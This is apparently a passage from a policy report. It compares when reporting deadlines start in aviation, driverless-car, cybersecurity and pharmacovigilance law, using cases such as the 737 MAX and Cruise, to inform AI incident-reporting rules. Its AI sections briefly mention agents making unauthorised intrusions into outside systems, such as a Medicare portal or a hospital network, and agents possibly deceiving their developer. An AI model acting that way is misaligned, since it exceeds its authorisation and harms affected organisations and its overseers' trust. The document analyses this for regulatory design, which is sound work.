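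The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found that people were filing more reports, and more complete ones. It also found difficulties in putting just culture into practice. The increase is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to the protections alone because the regulation changed several things at once.

They also mainly protect individuals. Third parties can still sue, and an airline may still fear bad publicity. An AI law that copied them would protect the engineer who notices a problem more than the company that has to report it.

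### When the manufacturer decides: section 21.3 and the Boeing alert

Section 21.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives aircraft manufacturers 24 hours to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA, starting when the manufacturer "has determined" that one has occurred. Training material from ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, has the same wording.

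The manufacturer has to reach more than one conclusion before a report is due. A failure is reportable only if it resulted in one of the occurrences on a list, as ARSA explains. A leak of flammable fluid, for instance, counts only in an area with an ignition source. Another paragraph of the rule covers defects that the manufacturer determines *could* lead to a listed occurrence. No report is required if the manufacturer determines that improper maintenance or use caused the failure. FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* lists three steps, with the 24-hour deadline applying only to the last: investigate the event, determine whether it needs reporting, then report it.

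There is a reasonable case for this, since manufacturers hear about many faults, most of them minor, and need engineering work to tell which ones matter. But the regulator may hear nothing about a fault that the manufacturer has judged minor.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a warning message, "AOA disagree", which was meant to help pilots spot a faulty sensor. Two sensors measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air (the angle of attack, or AOA). The message should have appeared when their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It was a standard feature, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, fewer than 20% of those delivered before the first crash. In September 2020 the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee published an account of what Boeing knew, based largely on the company's own documents:

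- **August 2017:** Boeing's tests showed that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. An internal review concluded that this did not affect safety, and Boeing put off the repair until 2020. A Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed.
- **August 2018:** Boeing produced a flight manual for Lion Air that still described a working alert.
- **29 October 2018:** Lion Air flight 610 crashed after one of its AOA sensors gave false readings, killing 189 people. By then Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.
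- **After the crash:** Boeing briefed the FAA about the fault.

More than 14 months passed between the discovery and the briefing, but Boeing did not necessarily break section 21.3. It had concluded that the fault was harmless, which is nearly the opposite of the determination that starts the 24-hour reporting period. A missing message is also not clearly on the list of occurrences, though the list does include the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument. The committee's staff accused Boeing of concealing the fault and of delivering aircraft that did not match the approved design, but not of missing the 24-hour deadline.

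Boeing's judgement also had some support from the FAA, which told the company in February 2019 that the agency's own review had found no unsafe condition. Indonesian investigators thought the alert mattered more, and concluded that its absence had left the crew significantly less aware of what was happening. The case is therefore weak evidence that a determination trigger lets firms hide known dangers. It is much better evidence that such a trigger can keep a regulator out of the discussion, because the FAA had no opportunity to challenge Boeing's judgement in 2017, though it might have agreed with it.

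The NTSB's list covers events, so it would not have caught the defect in August 2017, when nothing had yet happened in flight. To catch it, a rule would have had to require a report when part of an approved design did not work on aircraft already in service, which Boeing's tests had established. The acting head of the FAA later confirmed that the alert had to work on every MAX, whether or not safety required it. Under such a rule, the reporting clock would have started in August 2017, without anyone having to agree on whether the defect affected safety.

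### The system was on: automated driving

After a car crash, it can take months to establish whether a driver-assistance system misread the road, the driver misused it, or someone else was to blame. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required reports of certain crashes in which such a system was in use, whatever the cause. Manufacturers also have a separate duty to report safety defects.

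The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to a list of named companies and to two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A "Level 2" system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must supervise it throughout. Either kind counts as "engaged" if it was on, or if someone tried and failed to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

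Without the 30-second window, a manufacturer would not have to report a crash if its system handed control back to the driver just before impact, and could say that a human had been driving. The test is also easier to apply than one based on fault, because the car's records can usually show whether the system was on, while deciding whether it was at fault may take an investigation.

| What happened | Technology covered | Report due |
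|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Both kinds | 5 days after notice |
| A tow-away | Automated driving systems | 5 days after notice |
| Lesser crashes with property damage, including most of those under $1,000 | Automated driving systems | 15th of the following month |
| Materially new information about a crash in the five-day class | Both kinds | 15th of the following month |

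A company has *notice* once it receives facts, or even alleged facts, that would make a crash reportable, whether or not it has verified them. The information can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. This is a discovery standard that leaves almost no room for argument. If the alert that reached the hypothetical firm on day 10 contained allegations of this kind, a five-day report would be due on day 15, two days before the Illinois deadline. A company missing some details must file what it has and explain the gaps. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

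Because reporting depends on involvement rather than fault, companies also report crashes that reveal little about automation. If a speeding driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi and the airbags go off, the robotaxi's operator has to report it. The totals therefore can't show how often automated systems cause crashes. NHTSA has also found companies misreporting Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse. The agency has also had to weigh the burden on companies. Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* explains that the most serious crashes required a report within one day until the current order dropped that deadline in 2025.

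### A prompt report with the worst part missing

The one-day deadline still applied on 2 October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its September 2024 settlement with Cruise, gives the dates. Cruise filed its first report on 3 October, within the deadline. Earlier that day, it had given NHTSA a video covering the period after the collision. But neither the written report nor the follow-up report on 11 October mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.

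The trigger worked as intended, and NHTSA had a report the next day. A human driver had caused the first collision, so under a rule based on fault Cruise could have spent weeks arguing that it had nothing to report. But the report was incomplete. Cruise was asked on the form to describe events before, during and after the crash, and it left out the part that looked worst for its software.

Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that California's utilities commission fined it another $112,500. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it found four more that needed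 extra detail about the system's role or performance.

NHTSA had the video, and its form required a full account of what the car did, so it could show that the reports were incomplete. A regulator that received a promptly filed report about an AI agent would need something similar, such as the agent's logs. Otherwise it might not notice what the developer had left out.

### What an AI list could contain

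An AI version of these rules would list certain events and make them reportable whenever a model was involved. Two candidates are a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside computer system and the theft of a model's weights. Neither counts by itself as a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois. If listed, each would be reportable before anyone had worked out the harm, the motive or the change in catastrophic risk. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would be reportable whether OpenAI's agent had misunderstood its task, followed a bad instruction or deceived its developer.

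Engineers would need to be able to determine a model's involvement from records, as they can determine whether a car's automated driving system was "engaged". One possible test is whether the model sent commands to the affected system, or held a password for it, within a set period before the event. Thirty seconds would be too short, because an agent might write faulty code that a customer runs for months before it fails. But a period long enough to cover that case would also include many ordinary software failures.

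The word "unauthorised" would cause arguments too. Security testers have permission to break into some machines and not others, and a customer might give an agent a password that the customer had no right to share. A list would have to specify whose permission counts. It might also need to set a minimum size for incidents, like the NTSB's $25,000 threshold, to keep out trivial cases.

Someone who steals model weights by copying them leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not notice for months. NHTSA's approach fits weight theft better than a pure event trigger, because the rule specifies the event but the reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of it.

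Any list will also miss events that its drafters did not foresee. The NTSB has amended its list several times since 1988, even though aircraft change slowly compared with AI systems. The European aviation rule handles unforeseen events better because it also lets people voluntarily report anything they see as a hazard.

Some harms accumulate without any single event that looks like an incident. A recruitment system may wrongly mark down qualified applicants every day, or a chatbot may deepen a user's delusions over several months. The pattern appears only when someone compares many cases or conversations. By then it is hard to date the incident, so a list of events offers little help.

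Other events are easy to see, but nobody connects them to an AI system. After a plane crash, the wreckage carries a registration number, and a car that hits someone usually has an identifiable manufacturer. But a hospital that finds an intruder in its network may see only an unfamiliar internet address. The developer whose agent was responsible may have a complete log of the session without knowing that the hospital never agreed to it. Even under NHTSA's broad definition of notice, the developer's reporting period would not start until someone matched the two sets of records or alleged that the developer's model was involved.

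## Awareness and reasonable belief: cybersecurity and data breaches

Intruders in a computer network try to stay hidden, and the first sign of one may be a single odd login. Cybersecurity laws therefore need a reporting trigger for companies that know something is wrong but don't yet know what. Under the main laws in Europe and the United States, the reporting period starts once a company is fairly sure that a breach has happened, even if it has not found the cause or measured the damage. EU law calls this "awareness." A US law still waiting for its final rules calls it "reasonable belief," the term New York and Illinois use for AI incidents.

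### What "aware" means under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to notify a regulator when a security failure leads to the loss of personal data or lets someone see or change it without permission. Under Article 33, they must do this within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and must explain the delay if they report later. They do not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

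The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains when an organisation is "aware" of a breach in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). An organisation is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first carry out a short investigation, and the notification clock does not run during that time. The GDPR's trigger therefore falls between the first alert and the end of the full investigation, and is closer to reasonable belief than to discovery.

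In one of the Board's examples, a customer tells a company about an email that impersonates the company and contains details of the customer's real use of its service. The company becomes aware when a brief investigation finds an intruder in its network and evidence of access to personal data. If the customer writes at 9 am on Monday and the company finds the evidence at 3 pm on Tuesday, the inquiry lag is 30 hours and the report is due by 3 pm on Friday.

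The company has to assess the risk to its customers within those 72 hours. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, draws the same conclusion from separate EDPB guidelines, under which a company doesn't have to wait for a full risk assessment before it notifies.

Suppose the customer's email sits unread in a support inbox for three weeks. Under a literal reading of the rule, the company would be unaware until someone opened it and would face no deadline before then. The Board closes most of this gap by requiring organisations to act on any initial alert. If a breach did occur and the company was slow to act, regulators may treat the delay as a failure to notify. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. A company that lacked the means to detect the breach may also have broken a separate duty to keep data secure.

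Another of the Board's examples concerns a lost USB key holding unencrypted personal data. The organisation may never learn whether a stranger read the files, but it must still report because it is reasonably certain that it has lost access to the data, which is itself a breach. The clock starts when it realises the key is missing, even if it doesn't yet know whether anyone has read the files. The state AI laws offer fewer such grounds for early reporting, since the theft of a model's weights doesn't count until someone is hurt.

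The guidelines do not say how many hours the "short" investigation may last. Tavares, in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, a reply to the Board's consultation, called "aware" a bit vague and asked what counts as short and whether a company must supply evidence of when it became aware. The final text still sets no number of hours, but it says the first checks should finish soon after the initial alert in most cases, and it tells organisations to document a breach as it develops. Those records are probably the best evidence a regulator will get of the day an organisation became certain of a breach it had suspected.

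### The proposal to allow 96 hours

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Companies would have 96 hours to report, and the duty would focus on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. EU governments were still negotiating over the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) in late May 2026. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* lists committee amendments in the Parliament as late as 27 July, with the committee yet to decide and the 72-hour rule still in force.

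If the evidence the hypothetical firm had on day 14 made it reasonably certain of a breach, the extra day would only move its deadline from day 17 to day 18. The higher risk threshold matters more. At present, a company that can't tell how serious a breach is has to report it, because it can't conclude that a risk is unlikely. If only higher-risk breaches were reportable, the same company would have a better argument for not reporting it.

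### NIS2: a warning first, the cause later

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, requires reporting in stages. Article 23 applies to "significant" incidents, which include those capable of causing severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. An incident can therefore be reportable before it causes any harm. Reports go to the national cybersecurity response team or the sector's regulator. The last column of the table assumes that the hypothetical firm became aware on day 14.

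| Stage | Deadline | What it must contain | Hypothetical firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after awareness | Where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether other countries could be affected | Day 15 |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after awareness | Any updates, a first assessment of severity and impact, and technical traces of the intrusion if available | Day 17 |
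| Intermediate report | When the authority asks | Relevant changes in the situation | No fixed day |
| Final report | One month after the incident notification | A detailed description, the likely threat or root cause, the measures taken and any effects in other countries | About day 47 |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation files a progress report instead. It must then file the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

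The early warning requires very little information, so an organisation can write it while its engineers are still locating the intruder. The organisation reports the cause last, and the directive requires only the likely cause. The hypothetical firm reaches its determination on day 40, a week before its final report is due. If the firm had 72 hours from determination to report, the authority would first hear of the incident on day 43, whereas under NIS2 it hears on day 15 and still receives a considered account in the final report.

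Staged reporting doesn't shorten the time before awareness, however, because the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines both run from the moment of awareness. A 2024 Commission regulation that applies the directive to cloud companies and similar providers defines awareness much as the EDPB does, as reasonable certainty after an initial assessment. A firm that is slow to make its first checks therefore delays every stage. A hospital hit by ransomware may also have to send NIS2 reports to one authority and a GDPR report to another. The Digital Omnibus would introduce a common template for data breach reports.

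### CIRCIA: "hours, not days"

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The act will require companies in critical sectors to report a covered incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of *reasonably believing* that it has occurred. They must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The ransom rule is an event trigger that is easy to apply, because a company knows when it sent the money. CISA proposed counting from when the victim sends the payment, since the victim may never learn exactly when the criminals received it.

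Reasonable belief is harder to date. In its proposed rule of April 2024, CISA declined to define the term or tie it to a fixed point in an incident, because the timing depends on the facts. CISA expected that a ransom demand can create the belief at once, but that staff more often need to do some preliminary analysis to rule out harmless explanations or see how far the damage extends. It thought this analysis should usually take "hours, not days", and it proposed requiring companies to begin it as soon as reasonably practicable after becoming aware of an incident.

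Some companies asked CISA to treat reasonable belief as the point when they had confirmed or determined that an incident was reportable. CISA refused. It called reasonable belief a much lower threshold than confirmation, and argued that Congress would have written "confirmation" if it had wanted that standard. It expected that companies would rarely, if ever, need to complete a long investigation before forming a reasonable belief.

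By this standard the hypothetical firm was slow, because it took four days to get from an alert to a reasonable belief. If a competent team would have reached that belief in one day, the report should have been due on day 14 rather than day 17. CISA would probably have to pursue the firm for starting its analysis late, because the 72-hour deadline still depends on what the firm believed.

CIRCIA's clock starts when the company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, which seems to require that someone at the company actually believes it. Under Illinois's AI law, it is enough that the developer has learned facts *sufficient to establish* a reasonable belief. A company that refuses to believe an incident has occurred has a slightly better defence under CIRCIA. But CISA wrote about when a company "should have" held the belief, which suggests that it would judge the matter on the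 evidence.

American law also has a lower standard. A commentary on the proposal, published by JD Supra, contrasts it with the Defense Department's rule for contractors, which covers activity that "may have" occurred. The commentary is also positive about CISA's acknowledgement that companies need some time for preliminary analysis.

Most objections to the proposal concerned its breadth. According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, commenters complained that it covered too many companies, required too much sensitive information and did too little to align with other federal rules. They also warned that its definition of a reportable incident would flood CISA with minor reports. This last complaint is relevant to the reporting trigger because a low standard of certainty, like a broad definition, increases the number of reports.

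CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. It held further meetings with industry in June 2026, described in Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), and for now only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The text under review is not public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so the 2024 account of reasonable belief may have changed.

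American credit unions already have the same reporting trigger. In 2023, their federal regulator adopted a 72-hour rule based on reasonable belief, according to *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting*, a submission from the credit union trade association NAFCU.

### Whose knowledge counts

People in a large company learn of an incident at different times. An analyst sees the evidence first, then a manager, then the lawyers, and perhaps a week later the board. If each handover takes a day or two, the choice of whose awareness counts can move the deadline by more than the length of the reporting window.

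CISA expected subject-matter experts at or near analyst level, rather than executives, to do the preliminary analysis and reach a reasonable belief. The EDPB is less direct about whose awareness counts. It tells organisations to send information about every security event to a responsible person, who establishes whether a breach exists, and to report breaches to the appropriate level of management. The natural reading is that awareness begins when the responsible person establishes that a breach exists, and that the 72 hours include the time taken to tell management.

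Neither approach makes the deadline depend on a board decision. If either did, a company could postpone its deadline by leaving the incident off the board's agenda. By contrast, the separate deadline for US listed companies to tell investors about a cyber incident runs from the company's decision that the incident is material.

Notification can take longer when a contractor handles the data. Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides how and why to use personal data, and a "processor", such as a payroll firm or a cloud host, handles the data for it. A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay and doesn't have to assess the risk first. In principle, the EDPB considers the controller aware once the processor has told it. The GDPR doesn't set a limit in hours for the processor's notice, so a slow processor can add days to the notification lag without anyone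 missing the 72-hour deadline.

Ireland's privacy regulator has limited how far a company can rely on this. In December 2020 it fined Twitter €450,000 for failing to report a breach promptly and document it, according to CookieLawInfo. The Irish company responsible for European users' data used its American parent as a processor. Staff at the parent recognised a possible data breach on 3 January 2019, but the Irish company's data protection officer heard of it only on 7 January and reported it the next day. The regulator decided that the Irish company should have known by 3 January, because the delay came from a failure in the group's reporting process. Treating a company as aware of what it should have known is called constructive knowledge, and some product-safety laws include it in the statute.

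AI developers have similar arrangements with cloud hosts, outside testers and business customers. If a testing contractor sees a model break into a real company's network, the developer would count as aware under the EDPB's general approach once the contractor told it. The Irish decision suggests an earlier date if the contractor's warning was delayed because the developer had given it no one to contact. New York's reporting period starts when the developer learns the facts, so a regulator would have less basis for arguing for an earlier date, unless a court attributes the contractor's knowledge to the developer.

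A victim or another outsider may also make a company aware of an incident. In another EDPB example, an outsider tells a company that they have received a customer's data by mistake, and encloses proof. The company is aware at once because it has nothing left to investigate. If a hospital sent a developer logs tying an intrusion to the developer's AI agent, the developer would be in much the same position regarding the intrusion, but it would still have to determine whether the agent had deceived anyone.

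### Thousands of alerts a day

Regulators don't treat a company as knowing about everything its automated monitoring flags, because that could start reporting clocks for a large number of false alarms. Suppose a company's systems raise 5,000 alerts a day, of which five reflect real intrusions. If every alert started a 72-hour clock, the company would have 15,000 clocks running at any moment, and all but 15 would be for false alarms.

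The EDPB and CISA both treat an alert as creating a suspicion at most. The company becomes aware, or forms a reasonable belief, when someone has checked the alert against other evidence, such as records showing that an account opened files it had no reason to open. The alert does start a duty to investigate promptly, but that duty has no fixed deadline, so much of the argument after a late report will be about how long the investigation should have taken.

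It is harder to say when a company became aware of an incident if nobody read the alert. A monitoring tool might correctly label an intrusion as confirmed at 2 am on Saturday, with no one on duty until Monday. The EDPB's advice to direct alerts to a responsible person suggests that the company doesn't know about the intrusion until a person sees the alert. But the company chose not to staff the weekend, and under the GDPR it would have to defend that choice. CISA's proposed duty to begin analysis promptly is less helpful here because it applies after a company becomes aware of an incident.

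The standard for a reasonable response to an alert is also changing. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google-owned security firm's investigations of attacks in 2025, found that criminals who specialise in breaking in now pass their access to a second group in a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority warnings of a worse attack. If that becomes normal practice, a company that let such an alert wait will find it harder to argue that its investigation was prompt. Companies will also have more alerts to investigate with the same staff.

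### How long detection takes

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time from intrusion to detection was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Espionage took far longer to detect, with a median of 122 days, as did cases of North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false identities. These figures come from organisations that called in a specialist and exclude undetected intrusions, so they can't be generalised to all companies.

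Organisations found the first evidence of an attack themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders, such as other companies or the authorities, told them in 34%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the most common source, at 44%, because they want to be paid. According to figures from the same research quoted on longform.social, the median time to discovery was nine days when the organisation found the intrusion itself and 25 days when an outsider told it.

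In a typical espionage case, even a company that formed a reasonable belief on the day of detection would report on day 125 if it used its full 72 hours. It would report on day 123 with a 24-hour window and on day 126 with the EU's proposed 96-hour window. The length of the window matters much more in a ransomware attack, where the victim may know about the attack within minutes and other companies may be attacked next.

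Long delays in detection also make it harder to establish when an incident began. Intrusions involving the BRICKSTORM malware went undetected for an average of 393 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. A company may therefore know when it found the intruder but be unable to establish when the intruder got in. In that case, a reporting clock or outer limit that ran from the intrusion would have no provable starting date.

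Mandiant's measure stops at detection, so it doesn't include the time companies then take to notify anyone, which can be longer than detection itself. Services Australia took at least 50 days to report most of the breaches in its audit, over three times Mandiant's median time to detect an intruder.

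## Suspicion: drug safety and bank reports of suspicious activity

Drug regulators make companies report a case as soon as someone suspects a drug, and they look for the cause later, across many cases. The cause of a single case can be harder to establish than a computer intrusion, which a security analyst can often confirm within hours. A doctor whose patient falls ill after taking a new drug may never learn whether the drug was to blame, because the patient was already unwell, may take several other medicines, and might have fallen ill anyway.

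### Four items and day zero

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) is the European edition of an international standard for drugs already on sale, and took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026. Under it, a company can report a case once it has four items:

- **a patient** whom it can identify as a real person, for which an age or a sex is enough;
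- **a reporter**, such as a doctor, a relative or the patient, who is also identifiably real;
- **a suspect medicine**;
- **an adverse event**, meaning any unwelcome medical occurrence after someone took the medicine.

A social media username is not enough to show that a patient exists, and a message that "a few patients" became ill isn't yet a case. The company must try to obtain the missing information.

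Day zero is the date when anyone at the company, or at a contractor acting for it, has enough information to establish the four items. If the event is serious and unexpected, the report is due within 15 calendar days. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the product's label doesn't list it, and a company that is unsure must treat it as unexpected.

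None of the four items is a finding about cause. Under the guideline, an unprompted message to the company from a doctor or patient counts as implying a suspected causal link, even if the writer never mentions one. The company can add that it believes the patient's illness was to blame, but it can't withhold the case for that reason. The US rule, in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers adverse events "whether or not considered drug related" and gives the company 15 days to report after it first receives the information. Under the rule, a report is not an admission that the drug did any harm. After reporting, the company must investigate promptly and send any new information within 15 days of receiving it.

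The reporter's suspicion is what counts, so the company's opinion doesn't affect the deadline. This also makes the starting date easier to prove, because a letter or call log usually records it. If the alert that reached the hypothetical firm on day 10 contained all four items, the firm's report would be due on day 25, regardless of what the firm concluded on day 40.

Two of the guideline's provisions go further than the cybersecurity rules on whose knowledge counts. If a patient describes a reaction on the company's own website, the clock starts when the patient posts the information, even if no employee has read it. The company must check its sites often enough to meet the deadline. It doesn't have to search other websites, and the clock for a case found there starts when the company identifies it.

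The other provision deals with uncertainty about whose product was involved. A medical article may name only a drug's active substance, which several companies sell. Unless local rules differ, a company that can't rule out its own product must presume that the patient took it. Several companies may then report the same patient, and regulators have to remove the duplicates. A similar presumption for AI would require a developer to report an intrusion if it couldn't rule out its own model as the source.

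### Judging cause afterwards

A review cited in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) found 34 methods for judging whether a drug caused a particular patient's reaction. One of the most widely used comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden (WHO-UMC). An assessor reads the case and puts it in one of six categories.

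| WHO-UMC category | Roughly what it means |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and it subsided when the patient stopped the drug. Where a further test was needed, it returned when the patient took the drug again. |
| Probable | The timing fits, another cause is unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping the drug. |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. |
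| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible. |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data and expects to get it. |
| Unassessable | The information is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can put that right. |

The Naranjo score, published in 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions. The assessor adds up the points from the answers. A total of 9 or more means the link is definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful.

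Suppose a patient develops jaundice after starting a drug (2 points) and recovers after stopping it (1 point). If the other answers are unknown, the score is 3, or "possible". Weeks later, tests rule out other causes (2 points) and confirm liver damage (1 point), which brings the score to 6, or "probable". A rule that required a probable link would delay the report until the tests came back, or prevent it entirely if nobody ordered them.

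Experts can also reach different answers from the same file. Mouton and colleagues gave four experienced assessors 48 cases from South African hospitals, with two assessors applying each method to each case. The pairs chose the same category in 34 cases using the WHO-UMC categories, but in only 22 using the Liverpool tool, a newer flowchart. Hospital reviewers had already flagged all of these admissions as suspected drug reactions, yet the assessors rated the reaction definite or probable in only 19 of the 96 WHO-UMC assessments. A trigger set at "probable" would therefore have excluded about four in five of these assessments.

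This was a small study, and its assessors all came from one university department. Assessors may agree more after practising together. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, three pharmacy experts missed their target for agreement on five trial cases, discussed their differences and met it on the next five. In the main study, their agreement reached 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But experts at different companies who had never worked together would still differ, so a trigger that required a causal finding would lead those companies to report on different dates.

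Regulators can learn more by comparing many reports. In disproportionality analysis, they look for an event that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001), Evans, Waller and Davis developed a simple version using British reports. The figures below are invented.

| Reports about | Pancreatitis | Other events | Total |
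|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Pancreatitis accounts for 5% of the reports about drug X and 0.5% of those about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is one share divided by the other:

**PRR = (10 ÷ 200) ÷ (500 ÷ 100,000) = 10**

A related measure, the reporting odds ratio, divides 10/500 by 190/99,500 and gives about 10.5. Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2, and the chi-squared value was at least 4. The chi-squared value measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce. Drug X easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 71.

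If the manufacturer believes that gallstones caused eight of the ten cases and doesn't report them, only two cases remain. That is below the minimum of three, so the signal disappears. The company might be right about each patient, but not reporting the cases would prevent anyone else from checking the pattern.

A PRR of 10 does not mean that drug X makes pancreatitis ten times as likely. The database doesn't show how many people took the drug without trouble, and press coverage can prompt a burst of reports. People who need the drug may already be prone to pancreatitis. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, therefore treat the method as a first screen before clinical review of the individual reports. When Evans and colleagues applied the method to 15 newly marketed drugs, they got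 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably reflected the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation.

Earlier reports can make a signal appear months sooner. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* recalculated when signals would have appeared if every report had reached the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 15 days after the reaction began. For severe muscle breakdown with rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, the PRR signal would have appeared within about a month of the drug's release instead of after five to seven months. A company could not gain all of that time by reporting faster, because part of the delay came before anyone had told the company about the reaction.

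The FDA's database is also so large that many needless reports do little harm, and nobody has to investigate each one. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* counted about 18.3 million separate cases from mid-2009 to the third quarter of 2025, after removing 3.4 million duplicate records. AI incidents are fewer and much less alike, so an authority would have to read most reports individually, and a low trigger would create more work per report than it does for the FDA.

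### Clinical trials: the sponsor judges first

For drugs still in trials, the US rule gives companies more discretion. Under section 312.32 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a trial's sponsor, usually the drug's developer, must report a serious and unexpected event only if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it, meaning that some evidence suggests a causal link. The sponsor has 15 days to report, starting when it *determines* that the event qualifies.

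The rule describes three kinds of evidence. One case may be enough if the event is rare and typical of drug reactions, as some severe skin reactions are. One or a few cases may be enough if the event, such as a ruptured tendon, is rare in the people taking the drug. For common events, the sponsor has to check whether the rate is higher among patients taking the drug than in a comparison group.

The FDA adopted this filter in 2010 because sponsors were sending it many reports that meant little on their own. In a trial of people with advanced cancer, some patients will die of cancer whatever the drug does. Trial staff record every serious event, whether or not anyone suspects the drug, so a record is not evidence of suspicion in the way that an unprompted letter from a doctor is. A sponsor can also compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, which is impossible with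 spontaneous reports. If heart attacks occur in six of 500 patients on the drug and five of 500 on a placebo, the FDA would learn very little from six separate reports.

Sponsors kept sending uninformative reports despite the filter. Jarow and colleagues at the FDA, writing in *Clinical Cancer Research* in 2016, examined 160 randomly chosen safety reports from cancer drug trials and judged only 22 of them informative. Sponsors still risked more by failing to report an event than by reporting one needlessly.

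If an unexpected reaction in a trial is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor instead has seven days from its *initial receipt of the information*, so the time it spends judging the cause counts towards the deadline. The hypothetical firm would have until day 17 to report a death, compared with day 55 for a serious reaction that isn't life-threatening.

Companies also apply a test for causation to events that they collect in organised studies of drugs already on sale. In the United States, a 15-day report is due only if the company concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, it is enough if either the person reporting the event or the company thinks so, which means a company cannot overrule the doctor who treated the patient.

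### Medical devices

US device manufacturers have 30 days to report after they become aware of information that "reasonably suggests" that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The information can come from any source, and the 30 days start when any employee becomes aware of it. The deadline is five working days for events that require action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

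A device manufacturer must report a case unless it has information from which a medically qualified person could reasonably conclude that the device was not to blame. A trial sponsor, by contrast, has to report only if it has evidence that the drug may have been to blame. When nobody can establish the cause, the device case is therefore more likely to reach the regulator.

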